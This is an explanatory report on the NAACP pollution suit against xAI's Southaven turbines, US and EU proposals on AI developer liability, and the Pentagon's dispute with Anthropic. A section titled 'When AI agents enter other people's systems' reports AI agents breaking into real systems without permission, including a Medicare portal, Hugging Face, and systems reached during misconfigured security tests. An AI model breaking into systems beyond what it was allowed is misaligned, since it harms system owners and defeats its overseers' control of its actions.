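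The regulator still says the turbines comply with state rules, but they have become less temporary and more numerous. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, reports that the state recently let xAI run some of them for another five months, because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, were late. Lin put the number in the dispute at 69. The alleged pollution has also risen, to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. (SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI.)

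### The Pentagon's declaration about Grok

On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. A week later the Justice Department told the court it might get involved, citing a policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance", according to Utility Dive, an energy news site.

On 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice asked in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) to join the case as a plaintiff, alongside the NAACP, and then to dismiss it permanently. It attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley wrote that Grok was one of only four leading American commercial models able to support national-security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on Secret and Top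 Secret networks.

Stanley also gave an example from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to the declaration, a government version of Grok, working through the Maven targeting system, enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours (about 21 targets an hour).

This security claim is much more specific than the one in the copyright suits because it concerns a particular model, military customer and operation. But the figures measure speed, not accuracy, and Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the speed came from Grok.

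More importantly, the figures describe what an existing model had already done. xAI uses Colossus 2 to train and upgrade its models, including the Pentagon's, as Stanley wrote in a passage that ESG Dive quotes. Losing the turbines would therefore threaten future versions of Grok more clearly than the one used in Iran. Stanley warned that many military tools would suffer if the Pentagon couldn't deploy, refine or upgrade the model for lack of energy or spare computing power. In its memorandum, the government doesn't estimate how much of Colossus 2 the military needs or explain whether xAI could do that work elsewhere.

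Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also opposed the suit, writing that a shutdown would immediately and substantially disrupt the state's economy. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice rejected the security explanation, calling the motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies", according to WGAU's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report also notes that Musk was the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign. His donations are a reason to examine the government's evidence closely, but they don't make Stanley's account of Grok false.

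### The government's claim to control enforcement

The government argued that Judge Debra Brown, who is hearing the case, had to dismiss the suit regardless of the government's reasons for seeking dismissal. It did not ask her to weigh national security against clean air.

The government first relied on the Clean Air Act, which allows it to "intervene as a matter of right at any time" in a citizen suit. Someone who intervenes becomes a full party, and a plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The government argued that it could therefore join this suit and then drop it. It added that Congress meant citizen suits to supplement official enforcement, which is why a citizen must usually give 60 days' notice and send the complaint to the Attorney General.

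The government relied heavily on an example from *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). The Supreme Court imagined that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had caught a polluter and agreed not to seek penalties if the company installed expensive equipment. If a citizen could then sue for the same penalties, the EPA would find it hard to make such agreements. The government argued that a decision not to enforce the law at all deserves at least as much respect. But the public got cleaner water in return for the EPA's restraint in the Court's example, while the government had not obtained any pollution controls from xAI in return for not enforcing the law in Southaven.

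The second part was constitutional. Article II gives executive power to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Enforcing a law involves deciding which violations to pursue, and courts rarely question prosecutors' decisions about this. Penalties under the Clean Air Act go to the US Treasury, so a private group that sues for them looks as if it is punishing a company on behalf of the whole country. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his *Laidlaw* dissent that this turned such a group into a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

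The suit raises a real problem of accountability. If a president decides during a war that shutting a power plant would do more harm than its pollution, voters can hold him responsible. The NAACP does not answer to voters and does not have to consider what the armed forces need. Letting the president block the suit by bringing his own does not help much because, as the government pointed out, he would have to prosecute a company he had decided to leave alone.

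Several judges on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, share the concern. When the full court heard a citizen suit against ExxonMobil in 2024, Judge Edith Jones and seven colleagues warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Judge Eugene Davis and six others disagreed, but one of their three main reasons, that the United States supported the suit, does not apply to the xAI suit, which the government opposes.

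The power the government claims would reach far beyond AI. If judges may not examine the government's reasons, the government could end a Clean Air Act suit against a paper mill as easily as one against a data centre. In *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond calls the argument novel and says it might extend to other environmental statutes. No court has adopted the argument's central claim, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

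The government also accepted that Congress can let people sue over losses they have suffered personally, as it does in employment and antitrust law, which narrows its Article II objection further. If the nurse developed asthma and sued xAI for damages, the objection would not apply to that claim.

### Why Brown let the government in but kept the case

Brown ruled on the government's motion on 19 October. The NAACP had argued that the Act lets only the EPA's administrator intervene, not the Justice Department, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Joins DOJ's Legal Defense of Musk's xAI*. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, had backed the motion by July. Brown held that the administrator could join the case but could not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026).

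Brown's main reason was that Congress had already specified how government enforcement can block a citizen suit. Federal or state officials must bring their own civil action against the polluter and pursue it diligently. The EPA has brought no case against xAI or MZX Tech, so nothing blocked the NAACP's suit. Brown wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "for whatever reason" decline to enforce the Act. If a government could veto a suit by saying it preferred no enforcement, citizens could sue only when officials did not object.

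The Act's history gives some support to this reading. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, recounts that in 1990 Congress considered and rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA's administrator intervene, take over a citizen's claims for penalties and end them. Brown said this showed, at most, that some members of that Congress thought the administrator didn't already have the power.

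She also found the national-security rationale irrelevant to the motion. She had to decide whether the Act gave officials a power to dismiss, and a good reason for using a power does not show that Congress granted it. The government had little basis to complain that she had ignored Stanley's evidence, because it had stated in its own memorandum that its reasons did not determine whether she should dismiss the case.

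The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years if the technology to meet them is not available and the exemption is in the interests of national security. The government does not invoke this exemption in its memorandum. It probably wouldn't have been enough, since it applies to limits on pollutants such as formaldehyde, not to the permits required for a large source of nitrogen oxides. But the exemption suggests that Congress wanted security exceptions to have conditions and an end date.

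### Why xAI's own motion failed

xAI had filed a separate motion to dismiss, and Brown rejected that too on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her three conclusions: the Act entitled the NAACP to sue, the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, and citizen suits did not violate the Constitution.

The ruling on the turbines depended on federal definitions. Mississippi's plan adopts federal rules, and the NAACP's complaint quotes one under which a stationary turbine may still "be mounted on a vehicle for portability". Under that rule, a turbine on a parked trailer counts as stationary because it does not move while it is working. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. xAI's reliance on the state may still help it later, because the Act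 requires judges to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply when setting a penalty.

xAI's constitutional argument went further than the government's. The government had asked Brown to read a veto into the Act so that she could avoid a constitutional problem. According to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, xAI argued that the citizen-suit provision itself violates Article II. That would end these suits even when the government supports them.

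Brown answered that people who bring citizen suits sue in their own names and over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." A penalty would go to the Treasury, not to neighbours in Southaven, but the Supreme Court held in *Laidlaw* that a penalty can help neighbours by deterring the company from polluting again. The government accepts that *Laidlaw* binds Brown but has reserved the right to argue on appeal that the Court got it wrong.

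The two sides also disagree about history. In a 2020 opinion, Judge Gregg Costa of the Fifth Circuit traced the citizen-suit provision to English laws, older than the United States, that let private people enforce the law on the government's behalf. Early American statutes allowed similar suits, and the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group, says there is no evidence that anyone at the time objected to them on Article II grounds. The government replies that those private plaintiffs kept a share of the money, whereas Clean Air Act penalties go to the Treasury. It also points to the modern version, the False Claims Act, in which Congress expressly lets the government dismiss a private suit. That comparison may hurt the government more than it helps, because it shows that Congress knows how to write a veto and didn't put one in the Clean Air Act.

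Neither October ruling decided whether xAI broke the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, and the NAACP still has to prove them.

### The appeal and the crossclaim

Brown told the parties in a telephone conference in August that she intended to deny the government's motion. On 18 September, before she had issued either ruling, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, treating the delay in issuing a written decision as a denial. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI supported a pause in the case and told the appeals judges that the military relied on Grok for targeting. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case. Brown later called the appeal premature because her remarks on the telephone were not a ruling.

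Her October order gave the government until 23 October to file a pleading if it wanted to take part in the case. Moltzen reports that it filed a crossclaim against the NAACP that day. The government asks Brown to declare that its right to intervene includes a right to dismiss, and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States." It also wants the NAACP to pay the government's costs.

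The crossclaim largely repeats Stanley's figures and the argument that Brown had rejected four days earlier. Brown is unlikely to change her mind, but a formal ruling on the crossclaim might give the government something to appeal. The Fifth Circuit's judges, who split closely over the ExxonMobil suit, may be more receptive, and on further appeal the Supreme Court could reconsider *Laidlaw*.

The suit continues for now. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reported on 3 November that the NAACP still had the right to sue. Brown has not yet decided whether the turbines needed permits, and the request for an injunction is still pending.

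### How national security could affect an injunction

National security is relevant to whether Brown should shut the turbines down before trial, though it was irrelevant to the government's power to dismiss the suit. In the leading case, *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups sued over the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, arguing that the sound harmed whales and other marine mammals. A lower court let the training go ahead on several conditions, including that the Navy switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

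The Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

1. They are likely to win the case.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm before it ends, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.
3. The harm they would suffer without an injunction outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the other side.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

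The Court assumed that the sonar might harm the animals irreparably, but found that the Navy's need for realistic training against submarines plainly outweighed that harm. It gave great weight to senior officers' explanations of how each condition would disrupt an exercise, and it removed the two conditions the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice John Roberts added that "military interests do not always trump other considerations".

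The NAACP is now fairly well placed on the first requirement, since Brown has rejected xAI's argument that the turbines are mobile. The second may be harder, because *Winter* requires the NAACP to show that harm is likely, not merely possible. It will need evidence of how much pollution reaches people's homes and how it affects the people living there. If it has that evidence, the harm is plainly irreparable, because a court cannot undo months of breathing polluted air.

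Stanley's declaration bears on the third and fourth requirements. xAI and the government can argue that judges know no more about military AI than about submarines, so Brown should defer to the Pentagon as the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy. They can add that Grok is already in use in a war, while the Navy case involved only training.

But an injunction in *Winter* would have restricted the Navy's own ships. An injunction in Southaven would restrict a private company's power supply. It would affect the armed forces only if losing the electricity reduced Grok's computing power, xAI could not make up the loss, and the military version then suffered. Brown would need evidence for each step. xAI told the court in August that an injunction would significantly disrupt its AI services, according to a newspaper report summarised by Webull, but most of those services are not military. xAI also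 added turbines after the NAACP asked for the injunction, so a judge might think it had brought some of the disruption on itself.

The balance of interests also differs from the one in *Winter*, because the NAACP's members are worried about their own lungs, while the groups in *Winter* wanted to protect animals that their members watched and studied.

Instead of ordering an immediate, complete shutdown, Brown could order pollution controls, have xAI switch the turbines off in stages, or let it keep just enough of them running for the Pentagon's work. The last option would require xAI to say how much power that work uses.

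### What penalties would cost

A civil penalty raises much less of a security problem, because xAI could pay it and keep the turbines running. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. For one violation lasting 180 days, that comes to:

$124,426 × 180 = $22,396,680

This is about $22.4 million. The NAACP alleges several violations, so the maximum could be a multiple of that figure, but Brown could set a far smaller penalty. According to the Associated Press, SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion in June. A penalty of $22.4 million would be about 0.001% of that, so it could hardly stop the company from training Grok for the military.

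For the same reason, a penalty might do little for the people of Southaven. They would receive no compensation from it, and almost all of the money would go to the Treasury, though the Act allows a court to direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit public health or the environment. The air would get cleaner only if xAI fitted pollution controls or switched off the turbines to avoid paying.

Any penalty might also come very late. The ExxonMobil suit ended in June 2025 with a $14.25 million penalty, fifteen years after it began, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Preparing for Environmental Citizen Suits in the Gulf Coast Region*. If the NAACP's suit took half as long, the temporary turbines would probably be gone from Southaven years before xAI paid anything.

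## Proposals to limit AI companies' liability for injuries

The people who live near xAI's turbines will receive no damages from the NAACP's pollution suit, even if the NAACP wins. Someone who wants compensation for an injury normally has to bring a personal claim, usually under state law. Some legislators have proposed changing how these claims work for AI to protect developers, while others have proposed changes that would make developers easier to sue.

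### What an injured person must prove

Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, brought one of the best-known American lawsuits over a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its characters to seem human and keep children attached to them, without adequately protecting a child who talked about suicide.

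Garcia sued for negligence. In cases like hers, causation is often the hardest element to prove, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and, with some exceptions, held nobody else responsible.

She also sued under product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries that its defective products cause. In many states this liability is strict, so the claimant has to show a defect but not that the company was careless. For a defective design, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Software companies can argue that an app is not a product at all, since judges developed these rules for physical goods.

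In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies' main constitutional defence was free speech, not competition with China, and Conway declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

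A jury would find a defect in a chatbot harder to judge than one in a ladder. An engineer can inspect a ladder and find the weak rung, but a chatbot's reply depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on a particular rule that someone wrote. The chatbot may answer the same message differently the next day, and the company may have replaced the model before the trial. To prove that an alternative design would have helped, a claimant may have to show that different training data or another filter would have changed the conversation, which usually only the developer can test.

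The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few developers' laboratories. This overstates the difficulty in a case like Garcia's. Once a judge lets a suit proceed, the claimant can demand internal documents, and the chatbot transcript is better evidence than most people have when they blame a chemical for an illness. The institute's point is stronger when a criminal uses a model to help injure someone. The victim has no transcript and may never learn which model the criminal used, and the developer can argue that the criminal caused the injury.

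### Four proposals

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change these rules. None has become law.

| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | AI LEAD Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Developers whose AI licensed professionals use | Developers of frontier models | People whom AI injures | The public, through federal oversight; developers, from some state laws |
| Harms covered | Errors in professional services | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | "Catastrophic risks", such as help with nuclear or biological weapons |
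| What the company must do | Publish technical details, document limits, update both | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | Take reasonable care, warn users, keep its promises and not sell defective products | Design models to prevent catastrophe and prove it if asked |
| Exceptions to the protection | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud | Intentional or reckless harm | Not applicable | Not yet public |
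| Use of the race argument | None in the text | None in the text, but OpenAI hoped such laws would help America lead | Lists competitiveness as a reason for liability | None in the sponsors' reported statements |

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the narrowest of the four proposals in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would give a developer immunity when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client and the product made an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a "model card" describing the product's training data, testing and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

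The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), stressed that professionals would keep their duty to check an AI system's output, and that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". The office is right about immunity. The bill would not have affected Garcia's suit, for example, because no professional was using the chatbot to serve her son.

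But the bill could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a radiologist uses an AI system that misses a tumour. The patient can sue the radiologist if it was careless to trust the system. But if any careful radiologist would have trusted it, the radiologist was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. As medical AI improves, trusting it will more often be reasonable, so this gap would probably grow.

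The bill's definition of "error" makes the problem worse because it includes a false or incomplete answer if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm. The immunity would therefore cover many of the mistakes that are most likely to make a developer liable for negligence.

The required disclosures would help professionals choose a product, but the penalty for neglecting them would be mild. A developer that discovered a serious new flaw would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the delay caused.

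Lummis proposed the bill because she thought uncertainty about liability was slowing the use of AI in the professions. Her findings don't mention China or any other rival. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

### The Illinois bill

OpenAI backed a much broader protection in Illinois, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". These were harms that met a casualty or damage threshold and that a model had caused or materially enabled, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

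Victims could recover only if the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not met the bill's publication requirements. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that for highly dangerous activities, a company's fault typically does not matter at all. She said the bill was "setting the bar very low". Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

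The conditions were also easy to meet. The developer would write its own safety protocol, and the bill set no minimum level of safety. The bill required the developer to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model but did not clearly require the developer to keep following it afterwards. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had already said it would sign, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

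The threshold would have had the strange effect of making it harder for victims to sue when more people were injured. If an AI system acting alone seriously injured 99 people, each could sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but if it seriously injured 100, all of them would have to prove intent or recklessness.

A supporter of SB 3444 could argue that no company can pay unlimited damages after a catastrophe, so the threat of liability would frighten investors without ensuring that victims were paid. Congress accepted a similar argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act, but that law combines its liability cap with a fund to compensate victims, which SB 3444 lacked.

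An OpenAI spokesperson told Munis that the company hoped state laws would inform a national framework that "will help ensure the U.S. continues to lead". This is a mild form of the race argument, and it doesn't explain why leadership requires immunity from liability for mass casualties.

SB 3444 was still in committee in early April, with a deadline of 24 April (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, a transparency law modelled on California's SB 53 and a similar New York law (Dougherty, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Pritzker said the alternative was to let a few companies "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people".

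### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, have proposed a bill that would make AI companies easier to sue. When they announced it through the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compared AI with a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle the first legal dispute in Garcia's case by classing AI systems as products. An injured person could sue in federal court on any of four grounds:

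1. The developer took too little care over the design.
2. It took too little care over instructions or warnings.
3. It broke an express promise about the product.
4. It distributed a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken all possible care.

Someone suing over a design would generally still have to show a reasonable alternative, which is the hardest thing to prove about a model. Under the bill, the claimant would not need to show one if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else was solely responsible. That inference would help in a case about a delivery robot that drives into a wall, but less in one about a chatbot conversation, because nobody yet knows what ordinarily happens in such conversations.

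The bill would bar developers from using contracts to waive or unreasonably limit this liability, and states could keep stronger protections. It would also apply to suits over harm that occurred before it became law. According to The National Law Review, this raises concerns about fairness to companies that could not have planned for the law.

Durbin and Hawley listed US competitiveness among their reasons for the bill, arguing that clear liability rules make products safer and give developers certainty. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would instead set back American AI and the economy. Neither the bill's findings nor the Reason article estimates how much liability would speed up or slow down a developer.

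The bill does address one part of the race argument, the claim that American law binds only American companies. A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, and could not offer its AI there until it did. If a court still could not reach the developer, the injured person could sue the business that deployed the AI. American companies would therefore have a reason to choose an American model over a Chinese one. The bill would not affect AI that China's army uses in China.

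The AI LEAD Act had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. In October, a House Democrat circulated another draft meant to help injured people sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The Senate draft

The September 2026 Senate negotiations focused more on disasters than on individual injuries. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their proposal would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. The government would be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal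 court. States would not be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon.

Injured people normally enforce a duty of care by suing. Under the Senate version, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). None of the reported terms gives injured people a right to sue.

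The proposal's effect on victims of a biological attack depends on its exact wording, and the senators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Victims would be worse off than they are now if only the government could enforce the new duty and preemption also removed state negligence claims over the same risks. If the bill preserved those claims, victims could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence.

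The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan is clearer on this point. According to a summary quoted in The Hill's *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (2026), the draft "expressly does not preempt" common law remedies, which include negligence suits.

By late September, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

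### When AI agents enter other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into systems without permission. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Fortune, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration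 had connected them to the internet.

Under existing American law, the owner of a system hacked by an AI agent would not easily recover the cost of investigating and repairing it. Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute, lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access. A developer could argue that it never intended its agent to break in, and courts have not settled whether an agent's aims can be attributed to its developer.

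The Anthropic incidents may be easier to litigate than a chatbot injury because a claimant could argue that people carelessly connected a test to the internet, without having to explain why Claude behaved as it did.

The four proposals would give these victims surprisingly little help:

- The RISE Act would usually make no difference, because no licensed professional was using the agent to serve a client. Even if one had been, a break-in is not obviously a false or incomplete answer, so it might not count as an "error".
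- SB 3444 would leave the owners' existing claims alone, because the damage was far below its threshold. But if an agent had shut down hospital computers and 100 patients had died, the shield could have applied. OpenAI would then have had more protection after a deadly break-in than after a minor one.
- The AI LEAD Act would let individuals sue over financial or emotional harm, so patients might have a claim if an agent had exposed their records and harmed them. Its list of people who may sue includes attorneys general and individuals, but not companies or foreign governments. Hugging Face and the Australian government would probably have to use other laws. Australian patients would also have to persuade a judge that the Act covers harm suffered abroad.
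- The Senate draft might let the government demand proof of precautions, but a power to block a model's release comes too late if the model breaks into a system while its developer is still testing it.

The AI LEAD Act has a similar problem with testing. It applies its defect standard at the time of "sale or distribution", and a developer has not sold or distributed a model that it uses only in its own laboratory.

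### Liability as an incentive for safety

Liability is meant both to compensate people for harm and to prevent it. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applied this reasoning to AI disasters in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks negligence is too weak because a court asks only whether the developer omitted some reasonable precaution, and nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe. A developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model anyway, and avoid liability. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous AI development, so that developers must also consider whether to release a model at all. The Future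 of Life Institute's model bill would also impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Weil called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible" because it would instead limit liability.

Strict liability still fails when a disaster costs more than the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected yearly cost to the public is:

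$500 billion × 0.001 = $500 million

The expected cost to the developer is only:

$50 billion × 0.001 = $50 million

The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million a year to prevent the disaster, although prevention is worth ten times as much to everyone else. Even a developer worth $1 trillion might not be able to raise that amount after a disaster, because its shares would probably collapse.

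Weil's solution is to charge the missing $450 million through smaller accidents. If the model also has a 10% chance each year of a minor accident that reveals the same danger, a court could add punitive damages to each such case:

$450 million ÷ 0.1 = $4.5 billion

The developer would then face the full expected cost while it could still pay. It would also have a strong reason to prevent minor accidents, which may be the best warnings of a disaster.

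Weil's arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to know the numbers behind it, and experts might disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the minor accident caused $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 450 times that. Legislatures could authorise such awards, but companies would challenge them as unconstitutional.

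Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the AI Action Plan, objects that lawsuits are an unpredictable way to set technical standards. In a 2025 paper on private governance, he proposed that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have a safe harbour from claims over customers' misuse of their models. One advantage over SB 3444 is that someone other than the developer would judge its safety plan. But the certifiers would compete for developers' business, so the government would have to stop them from being lenient to attract it.

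Liability may also come too late, because an AI catastrophe that killed most people might leave nobody to collect damages. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could sue beforehand to prevent such a disaster. This is a reason to have regulation as well as liability, but it does not justify removing claims for smaller injuries.

### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which could pay victims more than the developer could alone. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices.

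So far, insurers seem to prefer avoiding AI risks to inspecting them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage at which SB 3444 would have begun to protect the company.

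Insurers struggle to price AI risk partly because they have few past accidents to work from. They also fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, are sceptical of AI insurance because they think years of cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure. They argue that insurers lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. AI insurers might do better if developers had to report accidents, as California and Illinois now require for some of the most serious ones.

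### Europe's new product liability rules

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for claimants to prove their cases. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached certain duties, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

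The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Some governments and industry groups had questioned whether Europe needed it alongside a new law on defective products. The Commission was also promising simpler rules to make European companies more competitive, and US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, denied giving in to American pressure. Axel Voss, who was guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, condemned the withdrawal and blamed industry lobbying. Concern about competitiveness probably contributed, but the proposal was already struggling to win support.

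The EU kept its law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

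Several of its rules address difficulties Garcia would have faced at trial. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls.

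A European parent in Garcia's position could still lose. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product, much as Conway separated the app's design from its characters' ideas. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, although a reader had injured her skin by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company would argue that harmful replies are information too. The parent would answer that the defect was that the software kept a distressed child talking, regardless of what its replies said.

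The directive would do little for the owners of hacked systems, since only individuals can claim under it. But it covers foreign products. If a Chinese developer sells a defective AI system in Europe and has no office there, the injured person can claim against the company that imported it or the developer's authorised representative.

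## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government cited national security to support OpenAI and xAI in the lawsuits against them. It also cited national security to exclude Anthropic from military work after the company refused to let the armed forces use its model Claude without restriction.

### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

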